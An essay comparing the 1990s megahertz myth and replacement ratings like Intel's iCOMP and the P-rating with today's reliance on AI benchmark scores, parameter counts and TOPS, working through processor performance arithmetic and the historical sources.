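# The Megahertz Myth and AI Benchmark Scores: Does the Old Mistake Predict the New One?

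## What clock rate measures, and what the comparison with AI scores claims

The megahertz myth is the belief that a processor with a higher clock rate is always faster than one with a lower rate. Clock rate is the number of cycles a processor runs each second, and manufacturers state it in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions). From the 1980s to the mid-2000s, many people chose personal computers by clock rate, and from about 1995 to 2005 Intel, the dominant maker of PC processors, relied largely on it to advertise its main line of chips. Clock rate is a good guide to relative speed when two chips are the same model, but a poor one when their designs differ. Apple, whose computers had lower clock rates than Intel's chips, popularized the name "megahertz myth" in a 2001 presentation.

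Since 2023, a number of people in and around the AI industry have compared model size, the rated speed of AI chips, and models' scores on standard tests to clock rate. The comparison implies that firms, governments and consumers who choose AI systems by one number will make the same mistake computer buyers did. Judging that prediction requires some understanding of what clock rate does and does not determine.

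### Clock rate and running time

A processor works in step with an electrical signal that rises and falls at a steady rate, and one full beat of that signal is a cycle. A program reaches the processor as a list of instructions, which are elementary steps such as loading a number or adding two numbers. One instruction may take several cycles. A processor that works on many instructions at once can also finish more than one per cycle. The average number it completes in a cycle is its instructions per cycle. Engineers often use the reciprocal, cycles per instruction, because it fits directly into the equation for how long a program takes:

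running time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock rate

A buyer who looks only at clock rate sees one of the three quantities on the right. The University of Vermont's course text *Basic performance metrics* (2025) works through a case where this misleads the buyer. Processor A runs at 3 GHz and needs an average of 2.0 cycles per instruction, while processor B runs at 2 GHz and needs 1.2. On a program of one billion instructions, A runs two billion cycles at three billion per second, which takes about 0.67 seconds. B runs 1.2 billion cycles at two billion per second, which takes 0.60 seconds, about 10 percent less time than A, even though B's clock is a third slower.

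The equation also explains why clock rate was useful for comparing chips of the same model. When two such chips run the same program, the instruction count is identical and the cycles per instruction are nearly identical, so their relative speed depends mainly on clock rate. An Intel 80486 at 50 MHz is about twice as fast, internally, as the same chip at 25 MHz. But when the 80486 is compared with a processor that has a different instruction set, such as the MIPS R4000, all three quantities can differ.

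Among early personal computers, the Apple II had a 6502 processor running at about 1 MHz, and the IBM PC had an Intel 8088 at 4.77 MHz. The 8088's clock was about 4.8 times as fast, but it ran one very common instruction, which loads a fixed number into the processor, at most 2.4 times as fast. The instruction takes 2 cycles on the 6502, or 2 microseconds. The 8088 needs at least 4 cycles for the equivalent, which take 0.84 microseconds (4 ÷ 4.77).

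That is the best case for the 8088. The instruction is two bytes long, and the chip takes 4 cycles to fetch each byte from memory. A separate part of the processor fetches bytes ahead of time and keeps them in a short queue, and the load takes 4 cycles only if the instruction is already there. Otherwise the load takes 8 cycles, or 1.68 microseconds, and the advantage over the Apple II shrinks to a factor of 1.2. A long run of such loads would empty the queue, because the chip would execute them twice as fast as it could fetch them.

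The example shows only that the ratio of the clock rates is not the ratio of the speeds. It does not settle which computer was faster, because it compares one instruction rather than a whole program. The 8088 had an advantage in the first term of the equation because it could add two 16-bit numbers with a single instruction, while the 6502 had to add them eight bits at a time. On that kind of arithmetic, the IBM machine did better than the load instruction would suggest.

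Instructions per second is a slightly better measure than clock rate, but it can still rank processors wrongly. It is clock rate divided by cycles per instruction, usually given in millions (MIPS). In the Vermont example it ranks the two chips correctly, at 1,500 for A and 1,667 for B. However, it leaves out the number of instructions a job takes. According to the University of Vermont text, a processor that does the job with fewer, more complex instructions can therefore have the lower MIPS figure and still finish first. Even on a single chip, instructions per cycle varies with the software and with how often the processor has to wait for memory.

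### Benchmarks, headline numbers and AI scores

Measuring running time directly avoids this problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare machines or AI models. For computers, the tasks are test programs and the score is based on how long they take to run. *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish textbook, describes this as the prevailing approach and cites the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes suites of such programs. The textbook also cautions that commercial interests make it very hard to compare computers without arousing suspicion.

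A headline number is the one figure that sellers use to advertise a product and buyers use to compare it with others, as clock rate was for PCs. A composite index is a single score that weights and combines several benchmark results. A non-expert buyer is a person or organization that chooses a product without being able to test what its headline number measures. The term covers a parent in a computer shop, and also a ministry full of engineers if they must write a tender for machines they can't try.

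An AI benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions or tasks a model gets right, as marked against a key or by some other checking procedure. One of the best-known benchmarks, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* uses the example of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic reported an MMLU score of 86.8 percent for it, against 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4, a difference of about 64 questions. The same two models look nearly tied on MMLU but far apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Claude 3 Opus scored 50.45 percent and GPT-4 scored 35.7.

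Developers therefore publish many scores at once. Companies mostly measure quality "by evaluation on a suite of task-specific benchmarks", Kathy McKeown of Columbia University told Communications of the ACM. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a single Intelligence Index, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A composite evens out the oddities of any single test, but its ranking depends on which tests its makers chose and how they weighted them.

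### Earlier versions of the comparison

Most published versions of the analogy are passing remarks, and most are about something other than test scores.

The best-known comparison came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at an MIT event in April 2023. Developers had been publicizing the parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, as a sign of progress. In remarks that VentureBeat quoted, Altman said there had been too much focus on it and that "this reminds me a lot of the gigahertz race in chips". According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, Altman added that the clock rate of a smartphone chip hardly matters today, although such chips are far more powerful than earlier processors.

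Altman had reasons to want attention away from parameter counts. Fortune (2023) pointed to cost as a likely motive, since training GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million. The Decoder later noted that GPT-4 was also the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company did not disclose. Still, his remark held up fairly well. By late 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, two open models with 70 and 123 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-4, though both were smaller than its predecessor GPT-3. Epoch AI's evidence was Artificial Analysis' composite index, so the case against parameter count relied on another headline number. The parallel with clock rate is looser after that, because Epoch AI did not expect models to keep shrinking and forecast that the next generation would be as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger.

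The AI hardware rating most like clock rate is TOPS, trillions of operations per second, which makers quote for the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of a chip that runs AI models. *TOPS of the Morning to You* (Bajarin and Weinbach, 2024) draws the analogy favorably, treating TOPS, like gigahertz, as a fair indication of *potential* performance. Bajarin and Weinbach are industry analysts whose firm advertises that it serves large technology companies. They say that, all else being equal, an NPU with 10 TOPS should do a task about twice as fast as one with 5. They add that TOPS is a theoretical peak, and that software, the fit between model and chip, and heat all affect the performance a user gets. The running-time equation applies here too, and comparing TOPS requires all else to be equal, just as comparing clock rates required processors from the same product family.

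Hardware sellers have criticized the number more harshly, but they still publish it. Maximilian Gerstl, a product manager at the computer maker congatec, calls TOPS the biggest culprit in the confusion over AI performance and concedes that congatec lists it too. The retailer Micro Center explains in its buying guide *What is TOPS?* that a PC needs an NPU with at least 40 TOPS to count as one of the new "AI PCs". The chips it names from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD are rated at 45, 48 and 50 TOPS, respectively. These figures could mean that the designers aimed for the threshold, but they could equally mean that the three companies were at the same stage of the same technology.

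Two other remarks are less closely related to the comparison. The technology analyst Benedict Evans put the line "MTOK replaces MHz" on a slide about the profusion of models, benchmarks and acronyms. Evans (2025) gives prices per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues against inferring the speed of an AI's thought from a graphics chip's clock rate of roughly 1 GHz. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, so a single cycle does not correspond to a useful step of computation. The mistake it describes is the old one about clock rate itself and has no bearing on test scores.

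Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement about scores, in about a page of *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a long survey that maps the parts of a computer onto the parts of an AI system. They call MMLU averages and leaderboard scores the "megahertz" of intelligent systems. In their account, marketing in the 1990s convinced consumers that clock rate was the sole measure of a processor, until the industry converged on broader suites such as SPEC and Geekbench. They expect AI evaluation to follow the same path, from aggregate scores to a profile of separate abilities and then to tests built around particular jobs. They also want worst cases to count for more than averages. They consider a model that scores 70 percent on MMLU and follows 99.9 percent of structured instructions a better component than one that scores 90 percent but often deviates from instructions.

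The advice may well be good, but its historical support is weak. The survey presents no new experiments, and its page on the myth includes no evidence about what buyers believed or bought. SPEC dates from 1988, before Intel's heaviest clock-rate advertising, so having a better measure was not enough by itself to correct the mistake.

The analogy also mismatches the two measures. Clock rate is a property of the chip, which one can measure without having the chip do any useful work. MMLU is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, so its counterpart is SPEC, the benchmark suite that was supposed to correct the reliance on clock rate. Parameter counts and TOPS are the counterparts of megahertz.

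A processor sold at 1.7 GHz really did run at 1.7 GHz, and the mistake lay in what people inferred from that. An AI score, however, can be misleading about what it is meant to measure, for instance when the test questions were in the model's training data. Lin and colleagues cite models that score 90 percent on standard tests and 2 percent on unseen problems, and call this the precise analog of the megahertz myth. Their example looks more like a faulty measurement than an accurate measurement of the wrong thing.

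### Four claims inside the precedent

People who invoke the megahertz myth as a warning about AI usually assert several things together. They are easier to test apart:

1. Buyers who cannot check performance for themselves rely on the headline number.
2. The number works within one product family and fails across different designs.
3. Sellers shape their products to raise the number.
4. Replacement numbers come from interested parties and bring faults of their own.

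Evidence that buyers rely on clock rates or AI scores has to come from sales, tenders or experiments, because chip benchmarks don't measure how people choose. Asterisk assumes that readers use reported scores to decide which lab is ahead and often which model to use. That is plausible, but it is an observation, not a measurement. AI buyers can also try a few of their own tasks on two chatbots and compare the answers, which shoppers in the 1990s mostly could not do with computers. An afternoon of such testing may not tell them more than a benchmark does.

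The claim that a measure fails across designs is about products. For processors, the equation establishes this failure in principle, and only the size of the errors has to be measured. No such equation exists for AI, and it is not obvious what counts as a product family (perhaps the small, medium and large versions that one developer trains by the same method). This part of the comparison depends on how well a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on the buyer's own work. If the models that lead on one benchmark lead on nearly all of them, a single score would be a useful guide, and the comparison with clock rate would fail here. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 scored level on one test and 15 points apart on another, which is a reason to doubt that rankings are that consistent, but they are only one pair of models.

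Sellers clearly care about benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test built from abstract puzzles. But such effort is weak evidence that scores mislead buyers, because working to raise a score may also improve the product, which is what a benchmark is for. The damaging claim is that the score rises while the performance a buyer gets does not, or that it rises at the expense of something the buyer needed more.

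When AMD and Intel each moved to model numbers to wean customers off clock rate, they devised the schemes themselves. Network Computing's *Hickory Dickory Dock, What Happened To The Clock?* quotes an AMD spokesman explaining that AMD's numbers drew on real application benchmarks, and an Intel spokesman admitting that Intel's would take "a lot of education". By contrast, Epoch AI, which sells no chips, now rates AI hardware with an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the raw count of operations per second, as Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Its neutrality removes one source of bias, but it still has to choose what to include and how much each part should count.

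## How buyers came to read megahertz as speed, and the first replacement numbers, 1984 to 1996

Clock rate was a sensible way to choose among the first PCs. IBM picked Intel's x86 design for its PC partly to be sure of several suppliers of compatible chips, and those chips worked in similar ways internally, so they differed mainly in clock rate. This account comes from ITBusiness.ca's *Is Megahertz Enough?*, which the market research firm IDC wrote with AMD in about 2002. AMD's chips then ran at lower clock rates than Intel's, and AMD wanted buyers to think the measure obsolete. But on the early years, the account agrees with the running-time equation.

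PC makers soon put the clock rate on the front of the machine. In May 1984 Eagle Computer released the Turbo XL, which had a button that switched its 8088 processor between 7.16 MHz and the IBM PC's 4.77 MHz. The slow setting was for older programs, mostly games, that relied on the processor's speed for their timing and became unplayable on a faster one. Many later PCs also had a small lit display of the clock rate, but it didn't measure anything, because whoever assembled the PC set the digits with jumpers on the back of the display.

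Magazines taught the same lesson. PC Magazine's *Working at the Speed of RAM* (1988) told readers that "the higher the frequency of the clock, the faster the microprocessor will work". That is true of any one chip, but by 1988 chip designs had begun to diverge. Intel's 80386, introduced in October 1985, handled data in 32-bit pieces and had twice as many transistors as the 80286. IDC judged that these changes improved performance far more than the rise in clock rate from 12 to 16 MHz did.

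Even PCs with the same processor and clock rate could differ a good deal in speed. Byte's *IBM Special Edition* (1989) tested a group of 386 machines, nearly all running at 33 MHz, under the heading "Megahertz Madness". The slowest scored 20.1 and the fastest 32.6 on the magazine's overall index of application speed, on which IBM's PC AT scored 5. Those two machines' processor scores were within about a tenth of each other, and most of the gap in their overall scores came from the disks. A 25-MHz machine that Byte had tested a year earlier scored higher than three of the 33-MHz ones. A buyer in 1989 could therefore find better information than clock rate, but had to read several pages of tables to get it.

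Short test programs that gave one figure already offered a simpler alternative. Two of them, Norton SI and Landmark, became the standards in PC advertising. Landmark gave its result in "MHz", measured against IBM's PC AT. The AT made its processor pause for memory, so a 12-MHz copy without those pauses scored 16, as the hobbyist Grzyb explains in *Landmark Hertz*. Grzyb had found a PC case with a front display labeled "LANDMARK MHz".

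Michael Slater, publisher of the chip-industry newsletter Microprocessor Report, described a misleading benchmark figure in *Benchmark Abuse* (1992). PC Brand was advertising a computer with Cyrix's 486SLC chip as 2.4 times as fast as one with Intel's 386SX at the same clock rate. The figure came from Landmark, a program so small that most of it fit in the Cyrix chip's tiny built-in memory. Cyrix itself claimed only 1.4 to 1.6 times the speed on real programs. When Slater telephoned PC Brand, a salesperson assured him that 2.4 was representative. A buyer comparing clock rates would have expected no difference between the two chips, so the Landmark figure overstated the Cyrix chip's advantage about as much as clock rate understated it.

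### Intel's survey of buyers

The best-known early evidence of what buyers believed comes from Intel, which studied the question in about 1992. Intel's background paper *The iCOMP Index* reports a poll in which about two in three PC buyers saw "a direct correlation" between megahertz and performance. Slater's *Intel Unveils “iCOMP” Performance Index* (October 1992) says many buyers thought a 33-MHz 386 was faster than a 25-MHz 486. But in figures that Intel supplied, a 25-MHz 486SX machine was 37 percent faster than a 33-MHz 386DX machine on a set of office applications.

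In its paper, Intel does not state how many people it polled, how it found them or what it asked. The wording of the questions matters because megahertz and performance do rise together within a family of chips, so a well-informed buyer could have agreed that the two are linked. The mistake about the 386 and the 486 is more telling because it is a wrong ranking, but Intel says only that "many" people made it. Intel also does not report whether people acted on these beliefs when they bought computers.

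Intel also had a reason to want the belief corrected. By the end of 1992 AMD was shipping more 386 chips than Intel, 386 prices had fallen sharply, and Intel's profits depended increasingly on the 486. In its annual report for 1992, Intel noted "a strong movement toward the top end" of its processor range and expected it to continue. But some 386s now ran at 40 MHz, so a buyer who went by megahertz could prefer one to a 25-MHz 486. Intel, which would later advertise mainly by clock rate, was losing sales because buyers compared chips this way, or at least had reason to fear that it was.

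### The iCOMP index

Intel's remedy was iCOMP, short for Intel Comparative Microprocessor Performance, a composite index for its own chips. Intel argued that a large company's computing department might spend weeks testing a handful of machines, and a technically minded individual might spend a dozen hours reading, but a non-technical buyer would spend only a few minutes on the processor. Such a buyer, Intel said, would never read separate benchmark reports but could benefit from a single figure that combined them. Intel likened iCOMP to the official mileage ratings for cars, which help in comparing models although no driver gets exactly the stated mileage. It also said that the index should supplement other benchmarks, not replace them.

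The index had eight categories, but Intel used only four tests to cover them. ZDbenchCPU, a processor test from the magazine publisher Ziff-Davis, had 68 percent of the weight. SPECint92, from the SPEC consortium, measured whole-number arithmetic in 32-bit programs and had 25 percent. SPECfp92 had 5 percent and the older Whetstone test 2 percent, and both measured floating-point arithmetic, which is calculation with fractions and very large or small numbers. Intel had found no suitable tests for graphics and video, so it used ZDbenchCPU and SPECint92 for those too. It based the 70 to 30 split between 16-bit and 32-bit software on an IDC estimate of what people would be running in 1995, and estimated the other weights itself.

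To rate a chip, Intel divided its result on each test by the result of a 25-MHz 486SX, the base chip. It then combined the four ratios in a weighted geometric mean, which means raising each ratio to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

iCOMP = 100 × ZDbenchCPU^0.68 × SPECint92^0.25 × SPECfp92^0.05 × Whetstone^0.02

The base chip scores 100 by definition. For the 486DX2-66, the fastest PC processor Intel sold in October 1992, the calculation runs as follows.

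| Test | Weight | Ratio to the 486SX-25 | Ratio raised to its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDbenchCPU | 0.68 | 2.51 | 1.87 |
| SPECint92 | 0.25 | 2.28 | 1.23 |
| SPECfp92 | 0.05 | 36.10 | 1.20 |
| Whetstone | 0.02 | 44.95 | 1.08 |

The product of the last column is 2.97, which gives an index of 297. Intel chose the geometric mean to limit the effect of any one extreme result. An ordinary weighted average of the same four ratios would have given 498.

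Those ratios of 36 and 45 are so large because the 486SX had no floating-point unit, the circuitry that does floating-point arithmetic directly, and had to do each calculation in software. Running SPECfp92 that way was impractical, so Intel estimated the score by taking the result for the same processor with a floating-point unit and dividing it by 15. That estimate alone raised the index of every chip with the unit by about 14.5 percent relative to one without it (15 to the power 0.05). The gap of 16.76 times on Whetstone added another 6 percent, for a combined increase of about 21 percent.

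The 25-MHz versions of the 486SX and 486DX show the effect clearly, since they differed mainly in the floating-point unit. Intel rated them 100 and 122. On SYSmark92, a benchmark that ran real PC applications from scripts, the DX was 1 percent faster. An engineer who did floating-point work all day would have gained far more from the DX than the 22 percent that the ratings implied, and a typist would have gained almost nothing.

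Slater printed the SYSmark92 results beside Intel's ratings, so we can use those results to compare iCOMP with plain clock rate. Each figure below is the second chip's result divided by the first's.

| Change of chip | Clock rate | iCOMP | SYSmark92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX-33 to 486SX-25 | 0.76 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| 486SX-25 to 486DX-25 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| 486SX-25 to 486DX2-66 | 2.64 | 2.97 | 1.78 |

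iCOMP did correct the mistake that Intel had found in its research. A buyer torn between a 33-MHz 386 and a 25-MHz 486 would have been steered to the faster chip and given a fair idea of the margin. In the other two comparisons, however, megahertz was closer to the application results than the index that Intel had designed to improve on it. The test machines were not all identical, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between 2.97 and 1.78 is not small.

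### Slater's objections and the second version

Intel attributed the gap to the 32-bit programs in its index, since SYSmark92 had only 16-bit ones. Slater thought it mattered more that SYSmark92 timed the whole computer, including the disk and display, while iCOMP covered only the processor and its memory. Slow disks hold back a fast processor, so the index exaggerated what a buyer would gain by paying for one. Slater remarked that this exaggeration was convenient for Intel, which was trying to move the market from the 386 to the 486 and then to the Pentium.

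Slater objected mainly to rating a chip apart from any computer. No one can test a processor without memory, and Intel had tested each chip in what it considered the best available system. The 25-MHz 386SX scored 77 percent higher than the 16-MHz version, although its clock was only 56 percent faster, because only its test machine had a cache, a small store of fast memory. Slater expected unscrupulous PC makers to advertise the chip's rating on machines too cheaply built to reach it. He also pointed out that a 33-MHz 386 with fast graphics might well run Windows programs better than a 25-MHz 486 with ordinary graphics, whatever their ratings.

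Slater would have preferred Intel to promote SYSmark92 instead, a suite whose later versions became controversial. It gave six scores for different kinds of application as well as an overall one. But SYSmark depended on PC makers to publish their results, and they were reluctant to do so unless theirs was the fastest machine. They had no such objection to a processor rating, because it didn't show how their particular computers performed.

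The formula was public, but probably few of the intended readers saw it. In January 1993 a recipient of Intel's consumer flyer complained in an online discussion group that readers had to send away to learn how the ratings were calculated. He guessed, wrongly, that they were just theoretical instruction rates. An Intel engineer replied with extracts from a brochure of about 26 pages and a telephone number for ordering it (Reilly, 1993, *Intel iCOMP(TM) Index*).

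In 1996 Intel replaced the index with iCOMP 2.0. A 120-MHz Pentium scored 1,000 on the old scale and 100 on the new one, the same score the 25-MHz 486SX had on the old scale. Intel dropped all the 16-bit tests and gave 20 percent of the weight to a multimedia test it had written itself. The rest went to four 32-bit tests: CPUmark32 (40 percent), SPECint95 (20), Norton SI32 (15) and SPECfp95 (5).

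Linley Gwennap, also of Microprocessor Report, noted that both changes favored the chips Intel was about to sell. The Pentium Pro design was relatively slow on 16-bit code, and Windows 95 still contained a good deal of it. iCOMP 2.0 rated a 200-MHz Pentium Pro 120 percent above the 120-MHz Pentium, but Intel's own tests with 32-bit applications under Windows 95 had found it 55 percent faster. Intel replied that the index reflected the purely 32-bit software that would be common in two or three years. Speed on future software was a reasonable thing to want from a machine meant to last several years, but the rating did not separate it from speed on current software.

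Gwennap's comparison also bears on the claim that a single number works within a product family but fails across designs. Scores on the five component tests rose almost in step with one another across Pentiums of different clock rates, so Intel's weighting hardly mattered. The Pentium Pro's scores were more spread out, and its rating depended on the weights Intel chose. Gwennap granted that iCOMP had been somewhat useful to buyers and to unsophisticated reporters. No other chip maker had adopted it, mainly because Intel would not let them help define it.

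Trust in makers' own figures had already suffered that year. In January Intel (1996) admitted that its SPECint92 results for some Pentium and Pentium Pro chips were inflated by about 10 percent because of an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into a processor's instructions. Its competitor Motorola found the error, according to Down To Earth's *A slip of speed*. Intel said its iCOMP ratings were unaffected. If the inflated results had gone into the original iCOMP index, they would have raised a rating by only about 2.4 percent (1.1 to the power 0.25). A composite index therefore dilutes an error in one of its parts, but also makes the error harder to notice.

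### The P-rating

Intel's competitors also wanted a replacement for clock rate once they had chips that did more per cycle than the Pentium. Microprocessor Report noted in October 1994 that AMD and Cyrix expected their next designs to be about 30 percent faster than a Pentium at the same clock rate, an advantage that megahertz would hide. The two companies did not want to depend on an index that Intel controlled. A smaller firm, NexGen, labeled its chips P90 and P100, after the Pentiums they were supposed to match.

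AMD, Cyrix, IBM and SGS-Thomson turned this into a shared scheme at the start of 1996. IBM Microelectronics' *Four companies announce new, simplified method for consumers to measure microprocessor performance* (1996) compared megahertz to a car's engine revolutions and the new performance rating, or P-rating, to its speedometer. The rating was based on Ziff-Davis's Winstone 96 benchmark, which ran 13 popular Windows programs, including Word and Excel.

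AMD, Cyrix, IBM Microelectronics and SGS-Thomson's *Processor Performance Rating (P-rating) Specification* (1996) sets out the rating procedure. A chip maker ran the Winstone benchmark three times on its own processor and averaged the results, then did the same for Pentiums of several clock rates in an identical computer. It lowered the Pentium scores by 1.5 percent to allow for random variation. The new chip took the rating of the fastest Pentium whose lowered score it equaled or beat. In the worked example, the lowered scores are 55.0 for the Pentium-100 and 58.4 for the Pentium-120, so a chip that scores 57.1 is rated P100, whatever its own clock rate.

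The scheme met much of what Slater had asked for in 1992, since it used real applications on a complete computer, but it kept megahertz as the unit. In the same example, the Pentium-133 scores 63.4 and the Pentium-75 scores 46.1, which is 38 percent higher for a clock that is 77 percent faster. The scheme corrected comparisons between makers, but buyers could still read megahertz as speed and wrongly take a P133 to be 77 percent faster than a P75.

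The makers gained from that habit. In February 1996 Cyrix listed its 133-MHz chip, which it sold as a P166+, at $621 in quantities of a thousand. Intel charged $632 for a 166-MHz Pentium and $321 for a 133-MHz one, according to Slater (1996), in *Cyrix, IBM Push 6x86 to 133 MHz*. Cyrix probably could not have charged almost twice the price of Intel's 133-MHz chip if it had sold its own on clock rate alone.

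The early ratings were accurate on the test that defined them. Slater's firm found that the 133-MHz Cyrix chip was 5 percent faster than the Pentium-166 on Winstone 96, but 2 to 3 percent slower on two synthetic processor tests. In June, Gwennap (1996) reported that Cyrix's 150-MHz chip, sold as a P200+, beat the 200-MHz Pentium by 3 to 5 percent on Winstone.

### Why the P-rating failed

IDC's explanation, in the article it wrote with AMD, was that buyers and the industry had both lost confidence in the rating. Buyers found it confusing, and it did not reflect how each of them used a PC. The industry distrusted it because each maker assigned its own ratings, without third-party verification or full disclosure of the underlying tests. When ITBusiness.ca published the article, AMD had just brought back a similar scheme of model numbers, so it suited AMD to blame the old procedure rather than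 the idea.

The documents from 1996 contradict part of it. The specification required makers to publish the test computer's full configuration with any rating, so that others could repeat the test. Cyrix (1996) advertised its P150+ and P166+ as the first chips independently evaluated under the system. Slater's MDR Labs did the evaluation, kept control of the tests, and promised to hold the test computer for a year for anyone in the industry to inspect.

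There are reasons to doubt how independent that testing was. IBM and Cyrix paid for the tests, and MDR Labs had helped to write the specification and sold certification under it. IBM's announcement quoted Slater's praise of the P-rating as "the first comprehensive and credible method" for comparing competing processors. It identified him as president of MicroDesign Resources, the lab's parent company, but did not mention the lab's part in the scheme. IDC was right that the specification did not require makers to have their ratings checked. In a later technical note, Cyrix itself chose the 300-MHz Pentium II as the standard for its M II-300 chip. This was at least a demanding standard, since the Pentium II had the best overall benchmark score of the 300-MHz processors.

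The charge that the ratings confused buyers is easier to support. Cyrix rated a 150-MHz chip from its first 6x86 line PR200, but rated a faster 150-MHz chip from its newer 6x86MX line only PR166. Microprocessor Report (1997) explained that Cyrix had changed the comparison from the original Pentium to an improved version, and that for the PR233 Cyrix changed it again, to the Pentium II. A buyer comparing two Cyrix chips could thus pick the slower one because its rating was higher. AMD dropped the rating for its K6 processor, saying that it would have equaled the clock rate anyway.

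How well the PR233, a 187.5-MHz chip, matched its label depended on the software a user ran. PC Magazine's laboratory tested it on a wide range of programs in 1997, and *AMD, Cyrix Lag on FP, MMX Performance* (Slater, 1997) reported the results. Slater disclosed that Ziff-Davis owned the magazine, the benchmarks and his newsletter. On business programs under Windows 95, the chip came within 2 percent of a 233-MHz Pentium II, as its label implied. On three image-editing tasks in Photoshop, it reached only 46 to 61 percent of the Pentium II's speed because its circuitry for floating-point and multimedia work was weaker. Compared with Intel's older 233-MHz Pentium with multimedia instructions, it was 31 percent faster in the design program AutoCAD and 15 to 36 percent slower in Photoshop.

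An outside auditor would have confirmed the PR233 rating, but a photographer who relied on it would still have bought the wrong computer. The rating was based on Winstone, which consisted of office programs, and Microprocessor Report observed that Intel's competitors had designed their chips for that kind of work. Most buyers did such work, so for them the rating was accurate and the design sensible. They also had little at stake, since Slater found that a 233-MHz Pentium scored only 2 percent higher on the same business test than a 200-MHz Pentium of the same type.

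## Chips designed for clock rate, and how the race ended, 2000 to 2006

By 2000 neither iCOMP nor the P-rating had displaced clock rate, and Diefendorff (2000) concluded in *Benchmarks Are Bunk*, an editorial for Microprocessor Report, that buyers might as well keep using it. The editorial is probably the strongest case for clock rate from those years.

Much of it was a case against the alternatives. Diefendorff wrote that single test programs often measure memory and compilers more than the processor, and that suites of office applications depend so much on disks and other parts that they can badly distort comparisons between chips. There was no agreed way to combine separate tests into one score. No business model existed to fund independent testing on the necessary scale, which also required the cooperation of processor makers, who were better off without it. Clock rate was at least easy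 to measure objectively. It matched Diefendorff's own impressions of speed well among chips of one design, and tolerably between similar designs such as Intel's Pentium III and AMD's Athlon. He thought it "about as reliable as any other benchmark we know of".

He gave no figures for this, and he was judging the chips then on sale. He also saw that it might not last, because if buyers treated clock rate as the benchmark, makers would design for it at the expense of speed. A maker can't easily fake a clock rate, but it can raise one by having the chip do less in each cycle. His main example was a chip that Intel would launch that November as the Pentium 4, with a "breathtakingly long" pipeline of 20 stages. Other, unnamed makers had privately told the newsletter that they were considering giving up some real performance for a higher rate. He expected any popular benchmark to cause similar trouble,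 since engineers had once added an instruction to suit a test called Dhrystone and were now tuning their chips' caches for SPECint.

### What a longer pipeline costs

A processor handles an instruction in steps, such as fetching it, decoding it, doing the calculation and storing the result. In a pipelined processor, each step has its own circuitry, called a stage. Each cycle, an instruction moves to the next stage and another enters behind it, so a full pipeline can finish one instruction per cycle however many stages it has. A cycle has to be long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so splitting the work into more, shorter stages allows a higher clock rate.

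A longer pipeline loses time mostly on branches, the instructions at which a program goes one way or another depending on an earlier result. The processor determines which way to go only near the end of the pipeline, so to avoid waiting, it predicts the direction and starts on the instructions that would follow. After a misprediction, it has to discard those instructions and refill the pipeline, which takes more cycles when the pipeline is longer.

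Take an invented program in which one instruction in five is a branch, on a processor that guesses wrong at 5 percent of branches and otherwise finishes one instruction per cycle. If a wrong guess costs 10 cycles, the average instruction takes

1 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.10 cycles

Doubling the penalty to 20 cycles raises the average to 1.20. If the longer pipeline also allows a 50 percent higher clock rate, the change in speed is

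1.5 × 1.10 ÷ 1.20 = 1.375

The chip with the longer pipeline is 37.5 percent faster. It would have matched the other chip with a clock only 9 percent faster. A buyer who went by clock rate would expect too much but would still choose the faster chip. The result depends on the software, though. If the chips guess wrong on 15 percent of branches, the averages rise to 1.30 and 1.60 cycles, and the gain shrinks to 22 percent.

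*The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, a 2001 paper by Intel designers Hinton, Sager and colleagues in Intel's own journal, describes the trade in much the same terms, saying that a 50 percent increase in clock rate "might buy only a 30% increase in net performance". It also explains why clock rate had worked as a guide for so long. Intel's chips from the 286 to the first Pentium had pipelines of similar depth and would have run at similar clock rates if made by the same manufacturing process. The Pentium Pro design, which the Pentium III inherited, had roughly twice as many stages and ran at about 1.5 times the clock rate on the same process. The Pentium 4 doubled the stages again, from 10 to 20 on the path that determines how much time a wrong guess wastes. To reduce that waste, Intel gave it a predictor that made about a third fewer wrong guesses. In the invented program,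 that improvement would raise the gain from 37.5 to 46 percent.

Intel wanted a longer pipeline partly because the Pentium III had reached its limit at about 1 GHz, and the company had run into trouble trying to sell a 1.13-GHz version. A finer manufacturing process would have helped but was still months away.

### The Pentium 4 in tests

Hinton and his colleagues compared the 1.5-GHz Pentium 4 with a 1-GHz Pentium III on seven tests that Intel had chosen. Dividing each result by 1.5, the ratio of the clock rates, gives the work done per cycle.

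| Test | Speed relative to the Pentium III | Work per cycle relative to the Pentium III |
|---|---|---|
| SPECint2000 (whole-number programs) | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Content Creation Winstone 2000 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| SPECfp2000 (floating-point programs) | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 3D games | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Even by Intel's figures, the new chip did less work per cycle than the old one on six of the seven tests. It was still faster on all seven, so within Intel's range the higher clock rate indicated the faster chip.

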